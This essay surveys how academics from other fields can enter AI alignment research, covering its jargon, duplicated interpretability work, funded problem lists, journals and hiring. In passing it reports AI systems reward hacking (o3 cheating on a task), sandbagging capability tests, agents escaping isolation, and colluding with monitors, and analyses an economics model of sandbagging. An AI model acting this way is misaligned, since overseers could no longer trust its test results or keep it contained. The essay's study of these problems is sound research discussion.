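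Garrabrant's classification also includes cases where a measure misleads even though nobody games it. Suppose a test score is the sum of a candidate's ability and an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A candidate who scores 4 points above average will, on average, have an ability only 2 points above average, because luck accounts for half of the difference. A statistician would call this regression to the mean and correct for it. That correction would not have dealt with o3, which cheated on purpose, but the term "Goodharting" covers both cases without distinguishing them.

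A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may not be the one its developers intended. Biologists could compare it to humans, who invented contraception even though natural selection shaped them for reproduction. Economists would think of an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. But an employee already has preferences when hired, whereas training creates the system's preferences, which may show only in situations that never came up during training. The word also presupposes a goal and a search, and a network may contain neither. The model that failed to detect pneumonia in unfamiliar X-rays, for example, had only learned a crude rule.

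A corrigible system lets its operators correct it, retrain it or switch it off, without resisting or deceiving them. Control theorists use a similar term, controllability, for a system that some sequence of inputs can bring into any state the engineer chooses. Corrigibility also covers systems that might have an incentive to mislead their operators, as an aircraft does not, so incentives matter as much as dynamics. The definition leaves open whose corrections should count when operators disagree, which a constitutional lawyer might ask first. The term could confuse philosophers, who call a belief incorrigible if the person who holds it cannot be wrong about it, as some have argued about pain.

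Instrumental convergence is the prediction that systems with different goals will share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Quanta Magazine also lists self-improvement and acquiring resources. The idea resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", things such as income and liberty that rational people want whatever else they want. An AI system would not need to fear death to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. The word "convergence" makes the tendency sound more certain than it is, because a system with a small job that is nearly done may gain nothing from more resources. Most AI experts in the 2025 survey had not heard the term, though some may have known the idea by another name.

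Learning these definitions isn't enough, because usage varies. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people who work on AI safety use even "alignment" in several ways, which leads to important confusions.

### Old methods under new names

Natural-language-processing researchers have made the best-documented complaint about rediscovery. By 2016 they were publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar, and in 2018 they held the first workshop on such questions. Meanwhile Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, was studying networks that classify images. He coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from a popular method that highlighted the pixels a network relied on. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that the approach was new in computer vision, but that its followers later moved to language models without engaging with the researchers already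 studying them.

Both groups use probes, small programs that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activity. The language researchers had learned to be careful with probes because, without proper controls, many seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from what a network had learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods inherit many of the same problems. Yet popular guides for newcomers often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out most of the earlier warnings.

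*EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023) gives an example of vocabulary making a literature harder to follow. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Machine learning researchers had studied this problem as "entanglement" since at least 2012, and had written enough about it for a survey. Olah and colleagues called it "polysemanticity" and attributed it to "superposition", and their early papers said little about the older work. A student who searched for one set of terms could miss the research that used the other. A physicist would know both "entanglement" and "superposition" from quantum mechanics, where they have other meanings.

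Casper had often heard people in the AI safety community tell junior researchers to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. That advice suits a beginner who would otherwise never start, but it makes duplicated work more likely.

Some readers thought Casper overstated the case. One objected that work can resemble an existing field without reinventing it, and another argued that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself. Casper acknowledged that Olah's group knew about the entanglement research and discussed it much more thoroughly in a later paper. The newcomers also made real discoveries. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with explaining how pairs of components inside a language model work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "ABABA". Earlier studies had mostly described such components one at a time.

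According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the boundary between the two groups has since blurred, and many people now count probing as a mechanistic method. But both groups belong to computer science and study the same models. Alignment researchers would probably take longer to notice that they had rediscovered a result from public administration or animal behaviour, because fewer people read both literatures.

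### Should forum writers write for outsiders?

David Krueger has urged alignment researchers outside universities to write proper papers. According to Transformer, they usually told Krueger that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Krueger replied that readers they didn't know might have valuable expertise. Krueger also suspected, cynically, that unpublished work protects its authors from competition, since anyone who wants to build on it has to talk to them.

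The researchers who disagreed had a reasonable case, even apart from the field's hurry. Peer review can be not worth the effort, since overworked computer science reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do the reviewing, as Transformer reports. One of Krueger's critics argued that alignment researchers should spend most of their time talking to each other in technical language, just as climate modellers should. This critic worked on neuroscience and had reached many neuroscientists by writing posts in their terms and emailing them. He thought peer-reviewed papers would have reached far fewer.

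Manheim, who writes both papers and posts, answered that this critic was unusually energetic. Manheim thinks many forum posts are not clear enough, and that their writers may believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly dismiss the work as a duplicate. Biologists can skip the basics because they learned them from the same textbooks, but alignment researchers disagree about the basics, so a skipped step is more likely to confuse even their colleagues.

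Ordinary words such as "goal" and "reward" can mislead a newcomer more than jargon such as "mesa-optimiser", because readers think they already understand them and don't look them up. Alex Turner makes this argument in *Danger of Suggestive Terminology*, quoting the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that names like "understand" and "goal" for parts of a program are "a major source of simple-mindedness". McDermott suggested giving the program a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

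In reinforcement learning, for instance, a reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust a network. The network does not necessarily want the reward the way a dog wants a biscuit, but a psychologist could accept or reject a whole argument because the word suggests that it does. One commenter on Turner's post agreed that the problem was common, but had seen it mostly among junior people and much less among senior researchers. If so, academics who first encounter alignment through a student group or an online thread may see weaker reasoning than they would find among the field's senior researchers.

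A preprint is a sensible compromise between a forum post and a refereed paper, because it goes online without waiting for referees. It takes longer to write than a post, but it has a summary, a reference list and a form that other researchers know how to cite. The writer may also find older work while compiling the reference list.

### What has become easier

Newcomers in 2026 can begin with much better material than the four series on the forum's reading list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a joint overview by researchers from companies, non-profits and universities, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a textbook in 2024. Courses such as AGI Safety Fundamentals put the main readings in order. The AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship offered up to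 five people $2,500 a month for three months to edit explanations for newcomers. A journal, *An Alignment Journal*, is also planned.

AI models may help even more. A professor can give one a forum post, ask it to explain the argument in terms of auction theory, and ask whether auction theorists have already solved the problem. A writer can ask the same question before posting. LessWrong's editor now lets AI tools such as Claude read drafts directly. Moderators have been warier of AI-written text, and an earlier version of LessWrong's policy barred first-time writers from submitting it. Under that version, a Brazilian economist could have used a model to read the forum but not to translate a first post.

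Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this helps senior researchers. The 31 academics AI Safety Support surveyed in 2021 were keen on reading lists and overviews, but that only shows demand. A good test would check whether readers could state an alignment problem correctly and spot a known result from their own field, since a reader can enjoy a clear summary and still misunderstand the problem.

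AI models could make such misunderstandings harder to notice. If a control theorist asks a model which concept in their field is nearest to corrigibility, it might answer that corrigibility is just controllability and give a fluent explanation. The control theorist would catch a mistake about controllability, but might need an alignment researcher to point out what the comparison leaves out.

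## Can an outside expert find a well-posed problem to work on?

Researchers who can follow the alignment literature still need a well-posed problem, meaning a question stated precisely enough that an expert can tell what would count as an answer. Alignment has more of these than it had ten years ago, but people in the field often disagree about whether solving a particular one would make AI safer. By the autumn of 2026, AI models were also solving many precisely stated problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

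### Why precise questions are scarce

Some of alignment's central terms have no agreed definition. In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team set out to develop debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The team acknowledged that its theory was about correct answers, not honest ones. A system that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is honest but wrong, so a theorem about correctness demands more than the team needs. The team asked for a formal definition of honesty, and mathematicians can't prove theorems about honesty until someone supplies a good one. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of questions for economists, also includes the question of how to model "more capable". Many plans for controlling powerful AI depend on the answer because they have weaker systems supervise more capable ones.

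It is also hard to tell whether a method works, because it has to work on systems that don't exist yet. One approach is to test whether a non-expert with an AI assistant, such as a junior doctor, can match a specialist. But the specialist can check the answers only because people understand the task, and such tasks may be unusually easy to supervise. Good results on current models don't show that a method will work on future ones either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

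A precise theorem can still leave out the risk that matters. Learning theory, the mathematics of what programs can learn from data, typically guarantees that a trained system will succeed with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.001, the system fails in one case in 1,000, and a statistician would normally treat those failures as random. UK AISI worries that a sufficiently advanced system could choose when to fail. The guarantee would still hold if the system behaved well 999 times and failed on the one request that gives it access to a power grid.

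A similar case comes from economics, where Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do is best protected by a contract that pays the worker a fixed share of the output. UK AISI points out that the proof rules out actions that could severely harm the employer, such as sabotage, but an alignment researcher cannot rule them out.

### Does the field lack a paradigm?

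Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Among other things, Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the standard worked examples that teach students what good problems and solutions look like. Physics students learn this from pendulums and inclined planes, but alignment has no equivalent that everyone accepts.

Alignment researchers don't agree on how to reject an idea. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has dismissed any algorithm for which it could imagine a plausible way to fail, which let it rule out most proposals on paper. It accepted that this might miss methods that work because of some structure in real models. Researchers at AI companies mostly test methods on the models they have. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving and others from UK AISI announced a non-profit called Resolution. They want to combine theory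 and experiment, but know of no single approach that is "highly likely" to succeed.

Researchers disagree just as widely about how hard the whole problem is. In a public debate in August, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky told Irving that current human institutions probably could not align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

The main objection is that the field has plenty of usable problems, with or without a paradigm. UK AISI's team thought that existing problems could keep ten times as many theorists busy, and that most of them made sense without a full understanding of debate. Current models also provide problems to study. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models, asks whether further training can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems without making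 it much better at attacking them. Researchers can measure that today, though a philosopher or an economist would probably need a machine learning colleague to do it.

Both sides can be right, because a field can have many precise questions and no agreement about which ones matter. In some versions of debate, a dishonest system can quickly construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent exponentially long to expose. One problem on UK AISI's list is whether better rules can prevent this. A complexity theorist could start on it right away, but its value depends partly on whether debate is a promising method. One reader of the agenda welcomed its subproblems but didn't expect debate to "pan out".

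AI researchers have this difficulty too. *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, by Anthropic's alignment researchers, describes some who want to reduce catastrophic risk but struggle to find work that will still be useful for future systems. Number theorists rarely have this problem in their own field because the objects they study do not change.

### From "Concrete Problems" to a list for each discipline

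People have been writing lists of alignment problems for more than a decade. MIRI's technical agenda, an early example, focused on problems that MIRI considered tractable, uncrowded and impossible to leave to earlier AI systems. It suited logicians and decision theorists because much of the theory at the time modelled an AI system as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Language models, which came later, do not fit this model well.

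In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which made the subject more approachable for machine learning researchers. The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. People need to supervise it without checking everything it does. It needs to try new methods without, say, putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It also needs to behave sensibly if it moves from an office to a factory. The paper suggests experiments for each problem, but most of these required somebody who could train an AI system.

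UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* is organised by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own subject. The section for economists cites work they already know. Its questions include, for example, how to stop an AI system from colluding with the AI that monitors it, and whether making a system short-sighted would make it less inclined to seek power, and how much less useful it would then be. These are good starting points, but many still need a model and a definition before anyone can solve them. The alignment team said that many of the problems on its own list of open problems were "not concrete enough to work on yet".

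A discussion under the team's agenda shows how such a problem can become more precise. The team wanted a form of debate that would survive systematic errors by human judges. A reader objected that, in a detailed enough model, every error is systematic. The team replied by assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions. The debate would then include a check of whether any choice of those questions could reverse the answer, and would report uncertainty if so. This is still a strong assumption about people, but a theorist can work with it.

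### Sixty projects from 800 applications

The Alignment Project offered outside experts money to work on this agenda. UK AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15m and closed applications six weeks later. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* calls for experts "who may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team strength. By February 2026, governments, charities and AI companies had raised the total to £27m, or about £450,000 per funded project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m.

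At most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, but 59% of those on the shortlist did. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks working with a research sponsor, who helped them refine the plan and explain how it would reduce risk. This help is valuable for an expert who has the right methods but not quite the right question. The roughly 700 applicants who missed the shortlist never got it, and had to work out a convincing question in six weeks, mostly from written guidance.

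Some winners were already prominent in AI, such as LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, and the totals don't show how many applicants were new to alignment. But at least one project clearly draws on another field. Eva Silverstein, a string theorist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on a training method inspired by the physics of energy conservation. Developers today can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will get when they train a model. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which may make the result easier to predict and influence.

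In February UK AISI said the second round would open in the summer, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Resolution, whose founders include members of the team that ran the project, has since received $160m from Coefficient Giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says a small part of that will go to researchers outside Resolution.

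### How two economists translated a worry about AI

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who lead one of the 60 projects, published an early result in September 2026 with Andrew Koh of Columbia and Google DeepMind. They work on mechanism design, in which researchers start from a desired outcome and look for rules that will produce it among people with private information. An auctioneer, for instance, doesn't know what bidders would pay, and needs rules that give them a reason to reveal it. Information design is the study of what each party should be allowed to know.

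Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply these tools to sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities because a high score would bring tighter restrictions. Their translation has five steps:

1. Describe the task with one number. The right action, θ, lies between 0 and 1. The AI system sees it and the human does not. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action and θ.
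2. Describe misalignment with another number, the bias b. The system would like to take the action θ + b.
3. Describe capability as the largest action the system can take. A system can hide its capability, but cannot fake capability it lacks.
4. Let the human announce in advance a cap on the system's actions for each possible test result.
5. Find the caps that minimise the human's expected loss, given that the system will choose its test result to suit itself.

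Suppose the system is a purchasing agent, and the right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1m. The agent has a bias, b, of £400,000, meaning it always wants to spend that much more than it should. If the human knows this, the best cap is £1m − b, or £600,000. The cap takes effect whenever the right amount is above £200,000, and the resulting errors are spread evenly from £400,000 too much to £400,000 too little. A higher cap would increase overspending by more than it reduced underspending, and a lower cap would do the reverse.

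Now suppose the human faces one of two agents, with equal probability, and can't tell which. The weaker one can spend at most £900,000 and the stronger one £1m. Applying the paper's formula for the human's loss to these invented figures gives:

| Biases | Best caps if the human knows which agent it is | Best caps if the stronger agent can sandbag |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker £100,000, stronger £400,000 | £900,000 and £600,000 | About £710,000 for both |
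| Weaker £400,000, stronger £100,000 | £600,000 and £900,000 | £600,000 and £900,000 |

In the first case, the stronger agent would fail the test on purpose to get the cap of £900,000. The human can do no better than setting the same cap for both agents, which raises the average squared error by about 12% compared with knowing which agent it is. Setting no caps would raise it by about 51%. In the second case, a good score brings more freedom, so the stronger agent has no reason to hide its ability, and the weaker agent cannot fake a good score.

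Bergemann and colleagues prove this pattern in general. Testing works as well as knowing everything about the system if more capable systems are less biased, but it adds nothing to a single well-chosen cap if they are more biased. This result is more useful to a regulator than a general warning about sandbagging, because it shows that the regulator needs to find out whether bias rises or falls with capability.

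### What the translation leaves out

The result assumes that the human knows how bias changes with capability, which is one of the main things alignment researchers disagree about. It also assumes that the caps hold, but a spending limit does little to constrain a system that can change it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though they were supposed to be isolated.

The assumption that systems cannot fake capability is also doubtful, since o3 faked it by cheating on its graphics-chip task. In the second case in the table, a badly biased agent that could cheat this way would receive the higher cap. An economist who hasn't read about reward hacking might not think of this.

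Squared error also treats every mistake as a matter of degree, although a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. Because the model takes the system's preferences as given, it cannot explain how training produces them. Bergemann and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that an auctioneer doesn't need to know how a bidder's brain works, and they see their approach as complementary to research on the internals of AI models. They call their examples "deliberately stylized".

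Their model of a weak AI monitor supervising a stronger system depends even more on its assumptions. They design a set of reward schemes that gets the human exactly the right action even if the monitor has a bias of its own. If the monitor misreports the stronger system's bias, the stronger system will sometimes take an extreme action, from which the monitor loses more than it could gain by misreporting. The proof requires the monitor to know the stronger system's bias exactly. An honest monitor whose estimate was off by 0.05, on the same scale from 0 to 1, would trigger the extreme action in 5% of cases.

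*Alignment as equilibrium design* argues that alignment researchers should think more about incentives and less about defining human values. It starts from the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the possible gain against the risk of punishment. A response on LessWrong raises a more basic objection to the whole approach, which is that incentives need somebody to check behaviour, while the harder problem is that "we want good behavior even when we can't check it". Mechanism design can handle hidden information, but it still needs something observable to reward.

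Despite these gaps, the translation gave other economists something to work on. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem reported in *What transactive energy already knows* that the paper had gone viral. A month later, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studied interactions over time, which Bergemann and colleagues had named as a gap in their own model.

AI can also give economists problems that human employees don't. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, studies a system that cannot tell whether it is being tested or doing the real task, because its operators control what it remembers, which an employer could not do with a human worker. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), enough tests can expose a misaligned system, or make it behave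 well in real use, as reliably as the operator wants.

Bergemann and Morris had help with the translation. Their coauthor Koh has a post at Google DeepMind, and the three thank, among others, Jacob Pfau, a UK AISI alignment researcher who later helped found Resolution. An economist without such contacts would find it harder to know which assumptions are safe to make.

### When AI can solve the problem

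UK AISI's plan in 2025 was to divide alignment into well-defined subproblems and pay outside experts to solve them. AI models can now do much of that kind of work. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) solved a decades-old problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one without relying on random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The running time of the best earlier algorithm of this kind grew slightly faster than that. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

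This ability is new. In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, he was reporting major results every few days. If a visiting mathematician mainly contributes to alignment by proving theorems that others have stated, an AI subscription may soon be cheaper and faster.

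The expert's role could then shift to posing problems and judging answers. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computing in 2009, and an AI system proved it in 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and think the best human researchers are still better than AI at deciding which theorems to prove. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI agents to be good at running alignment experiments, but counts designing the measures, often the hardest part, as conceptual research.

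Cryptographers show what outsiders could offer. They turned the vague idea of a secure message into precise definitions, such as one under which an eavesdropper learns nothing useful from the encrypted text. RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* describes a new non-profit whose founders, some of them cryptographers, want to write similarly precise definitions for AI safety. These definitions would also give AI systems worthwhile theorems to prove.

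This role may not last, or may not suit outsiders. AI models may also learn to pose good problems, and forecasts of what they cannot do have a poor track record. The ability to pose good problems may also depend on solving them. RESI notes that definitions and constructions in cryptography develop together, so researchers who leave every proof to a machine may lose their sense of which definitions work.

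Judging answers is becoming harder as well. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. Moshkovitz calls the paper "impossible to read" without AI help in a post on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), though she also imagines a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas. A program called Lean had checked this proof, as it has many of the others, but Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement. It could certify every theorem about spending caps without detecting that a real system can fake its test score.

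A misaligned AI system might produce safety research that looks convincing but is subtly wrong. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. An outside expert is better prepared for the first. A good economist, for example, can find a bad assumption in an economic model whether a person or an AI system wrote it, but would need knowledge of alignment to judge whether the AI system is trustworthy.

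The shift could therefore make the first months harder for a newcomer. Under UK AISI's original plan, a complexity theorist could have contributed a proof while knowing little about AI, whereas choosing the problem requires knowing how AI systems fail and what other researchers have tried. But AI also makes it much faster to test a formulation. An economist could try ten definitions of sandbagging in a week, have a model work out what follows from each, and take the two most promising to an alignment researcher.

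## Do publications and credentials carry over in either direction?

Publications lose value in both directions, but how much depends on the discipline and the kind of work. If an established economist solves a problem in alignment, other economists may not know what the result is worth, and alignment researchers may not care about the economist's earlier papers.

### What a promotion committee can count

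Promotion committee members often work on different subjects from the candidate, so they rely on outside letters and on where the work appeared. This matters most to associate professors seeking promotion. Full professors notice it when they apply for grants or when their postdocs look for jobs.

Disciplines value different publication venues. At leading economics departments, a handful of journals matter most, and a paper can take years to be published in one. Computer scientists treat selective conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML as their main venues, and several referees read each full paper. In philosophy or biology, a conference paper usually means a talk, so somebody has to explain to a committee in those fields that NeurIPS rejects most submissions.

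In mathematics, physics and economics, colleagues may read and cite a preprint long before a journal accepts it, but a committee will ask where it will be published. A forum post counts as outreach at best, even if alignment researchers have debated it for years. Some systems are more flexible. Britain's national research assessment formally judges each piece of work on its merits, regardless of where it appeared, though the judges still come from the researcher's own discipline.

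Conceptual and theoretical alignment work fits poorly in all of these venues. Suppose a mathematician proves that a kind of supervision fails once an AI system is more capable than its supervisor. A referee for a mathematics journal may find the proof too easy, because the hard part was choosing the definitions. An economics referee may wonder why anyone would make those assumptions. Reviewers at a machine learning conference may ask for experiments on current models.

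The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, similarly argue that traditional journals are often unfamiliar with the questions that motivate alignment research, while machine learning conferences put too much emphasis on short-term gains in model capabilities. Workshops sometimes support good alignment research but don't provide the formal publications that careers depend on. On forums, only the most popular work tends to get a thorough expert review, and universities give the experts no credit for writing one.

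The founders have a reason to make this gap look large. A reader of Transformer's article on the field's insularity objected that most participants in the MATS training programme do publish at a main conference. This is one commenter's claim about people at the start of their careers, but much alignment research is ordinary machine learning. Some economists could also publish alignment work in their own field. The paper on sandbagging by Bergemann, Koh and Morris is recognisably mechanism design, so an economics journal could referee it much as it would a paper on auctions. A paper offering a better definition of corrigibility would be harder to place in a journal.

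### Why some alignment researchers don't publish

*Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) condenses a few conversations with alignment researchers outside universities and AI companies about why they didn't publish. They had enough contacts already, didn't know how to write machine learning papers or were too busy. Krueger calls this a stylised account, so it doesn't show how common each reason was. Krueger thought these researchers had no incentive to publish, and that funders should therefore make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess. One commenter replied that thousands of academics already work under that condition, and doubted that another dozen would change much. Another argued that publication is a public good, which self-interested researchers will produce too little of because they do the work and other people get most of the benefit.

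These incentives affect outside researchers because their co-authors may not need papers. A statistician might work for a year with two people at a non-profit whose donors want results quickly and are satisfied with a clear forum post. A journal article might take several more months, and only the statistician needs it. They should probably agree at the start on who will write it.

Authors who publish only on a forum can also get less credit. A commenter on Krueger's post warned that such authors get fewer citations and risk having their ideas stolen. Another had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, some of whom responded, in effect, "never heard of the author, I assume there is a reason for that". Physicists, at least, would not react this way to a famous physicist. Publishing habits seem to be changing, and a later comment described significant movement towards academic publishing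 over the previous two years.

### A journal for alignment

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions, as the editors had planned. The journal's homepage lists a paper under review about who should approve the actions of AI agents that may be misaligned.

The Alignment Journal pays referees, which most journals don't do, and gives them a bonus for finishing early. While planning the journal, its founders published a sample schedule in which an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $500 and an excellent one $1,000. Either would earn another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. The money may persuade a busy mathematician to check an unfamiliar proof. The founders acknowledge that the payments could also look like another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic funds, and that some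 reviewers, including most staff of American national laboratories, may not accept them.

Under the founders' plan, reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer also writes a summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, which appears beside the abstract. This could help a promotion committee more than the journal's name does, since a dean who can't follow the paper can read an independent expert's assessment of it.

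The summaries can be frank, however. The founders tried them out at a 2025 conference, where Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper on decision theory. Herrmann thought its account of what makes a decision problem fair could advance the subject, but warned that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". This review might impress a philosophy department, but probably not a mathematics department.

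The Alignment Journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". They also invite impossibility results, refutations and failed attempts at formalisation if the author can explain why they failed. They particularly welcome work that connects alignment with fields such as mechanism design, causal inference, information theory, statistical physics and moral philosophy.

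For now, the editors are unlikely to review papers in four areas:

- human-AI interaction
- cognitive science and mathematical psychology
- the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI
- security engineering, including the protection of model weights

The journal's team may add these areas as the board grows, since its members' expertise influences the scope. When a reader of the first announcement asked about speculative philosophy, one of the team also said that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. This caution is a sensible way to build a reputation, but it means psychologists, sociologists and lawyers gain little from the journal so far, even though the AI Security Institute counts cognitive science among the disciplines alignment needs.

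The journal's editors and advisers may lend it some credibility. Its eight senior editors include the mathematician Daniel Murfet, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the theoretical neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, and computer scientists such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Scott Aaronson and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman are among its seven advisers. The founders have also promised the identifiers that university databases expect, including a permanent one for each paper. But the journal only opened in October, so it has no track record for a committee to judge.

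Authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or at a conference, so an associate professor of economics must decide whether to send a paper to alignment researchers or to a journal the promotion committee knows. One project might yield two papers, with a general theorem for economists and an application for alignment researchers, but writing both takes more work. Rejection is also more public than usual, because the editors list papers while they are under review and readers can work out which ones never appeared. Machine learning researchers are used to this, but a senior historian might find it humiliating.

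The founders have had some trouble addressing outsiders. One reader asked whether they had deliberately written their first announcement for LessWrong users, and listed phrases that might put off other academics, such as "key bets" and "credibly status-accruing". A team member replied that they were trying to reach both groups and that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording. The later statement of scope reads much more like an ordinary journal's.

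### What employers look for

Some researchers' reputations have carried over into alignment. Tsimerman, a professor of mathematics at Toronto, now also works on AI safety at OpenAI. Murfet, who held the equivalent of a tenured post at Melbourne, now heads research at Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Few people have a Fields Medal, as Tsimerman does, so Murfet's case is more encouraging for a typical professor. His earlier work was partly in algebraic geometry, which is also the basis of the statistical theory he now applies to neural networks, so an employer could easily see its relevance.

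Other experienced people have found the move harder. In 2026 interviewers spoke with 18 professionals who were seriously trying to enter AI safety, and with seven organisation leaders and talent specialists. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, but few were researchers. They came from technology, policy, law, consulting, operations and similar fields. Most had come forward through an earlier article about how the field recruits, so the interviews probably overrepresent people with complaints.

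Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that measured familiarity with the community more than professional competence, such as which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had taken part in and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations said they struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. One candidate, with ten years' experience in product development, heard that building something would help by showing initiative, but nobody could say what to build.

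Selection can also take a long time. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the professionals eventually felt that further effort was unsustainable. A tenured professor has even less reason to put up with this, and would probably prefer to start by collaborating with someone at the organisation.

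Employers have good reasons to be cautious about CVs. One received 670 applications for a single post. Some applicants now tailor their CVs so closely to the advertisement that they can't discuss the experience they list. Another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Testing what people can do is fairer than relying on titles, provided the test fits the job, but in one case the test measured a skill other than the main one in the job description.

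Academics have an advantage over the managers and consultants in these interviews because a research director can read their papers. But a director from another field may not know how selective the journals are. Some people in AI safety may also distrust universities. Bo and colleagues report that a student in the field suspected a prejudice that "a lot of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia".

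Online visibility also matters. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have less incentive to publish at conferences if their influence mostly depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". A professor of inorganic chemistry may not have a Twitter account. The field has long judged people by what they write about alignment, so a good forum post may impress an alignment employer more than ten chemistry papers, even though it would count for nothing in chemistry.

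### When the method counts for less

Researchers also bring their methods, and alignment researchers value some methods more than others. Bo and colleagues asked the 93 people in their survey how useful various approaches would be for studying four possible harms from AI, including human extinction. The approaches included some with human subjects, such as testing a remedy with users, and some without, such as developing an automated benchmark.

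By the survey's estimates, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated the human methods 0.74 points higher than the alternatives for a serious harm that already exists. Among technical researchers, the gap was 0.42 points for an existing harm and 0.09 for a serious future harm. Technical researchers thus saw a clear advantage in human studies of present dangers, but almost none for future dangers like extinction, which worry many alignment researchers most.

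This is partly reasonable, since nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet. But some questions about future risks are also about how people behave today. A psychologist could test how often supervisors notice that an AI system is misleading them, or how quickly they stop checking once it has been right a hundred times.

Unfamiliarity seems to explain some of the difference. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A colleague with a more social approach replied, in effect, that a careful interviewer can learn a lot from ten people, but an obsession with scale makes this hard to explain. Experts in clinical trials should have an easier time, since two interviewees reported that many researchers prefer "uplift" studies, which are randomised trials that measure how much AI improves what people can do. Bo and colleagues complain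 that the researchers who run these trials rarely use what social scientists already know about making experiments realistic.

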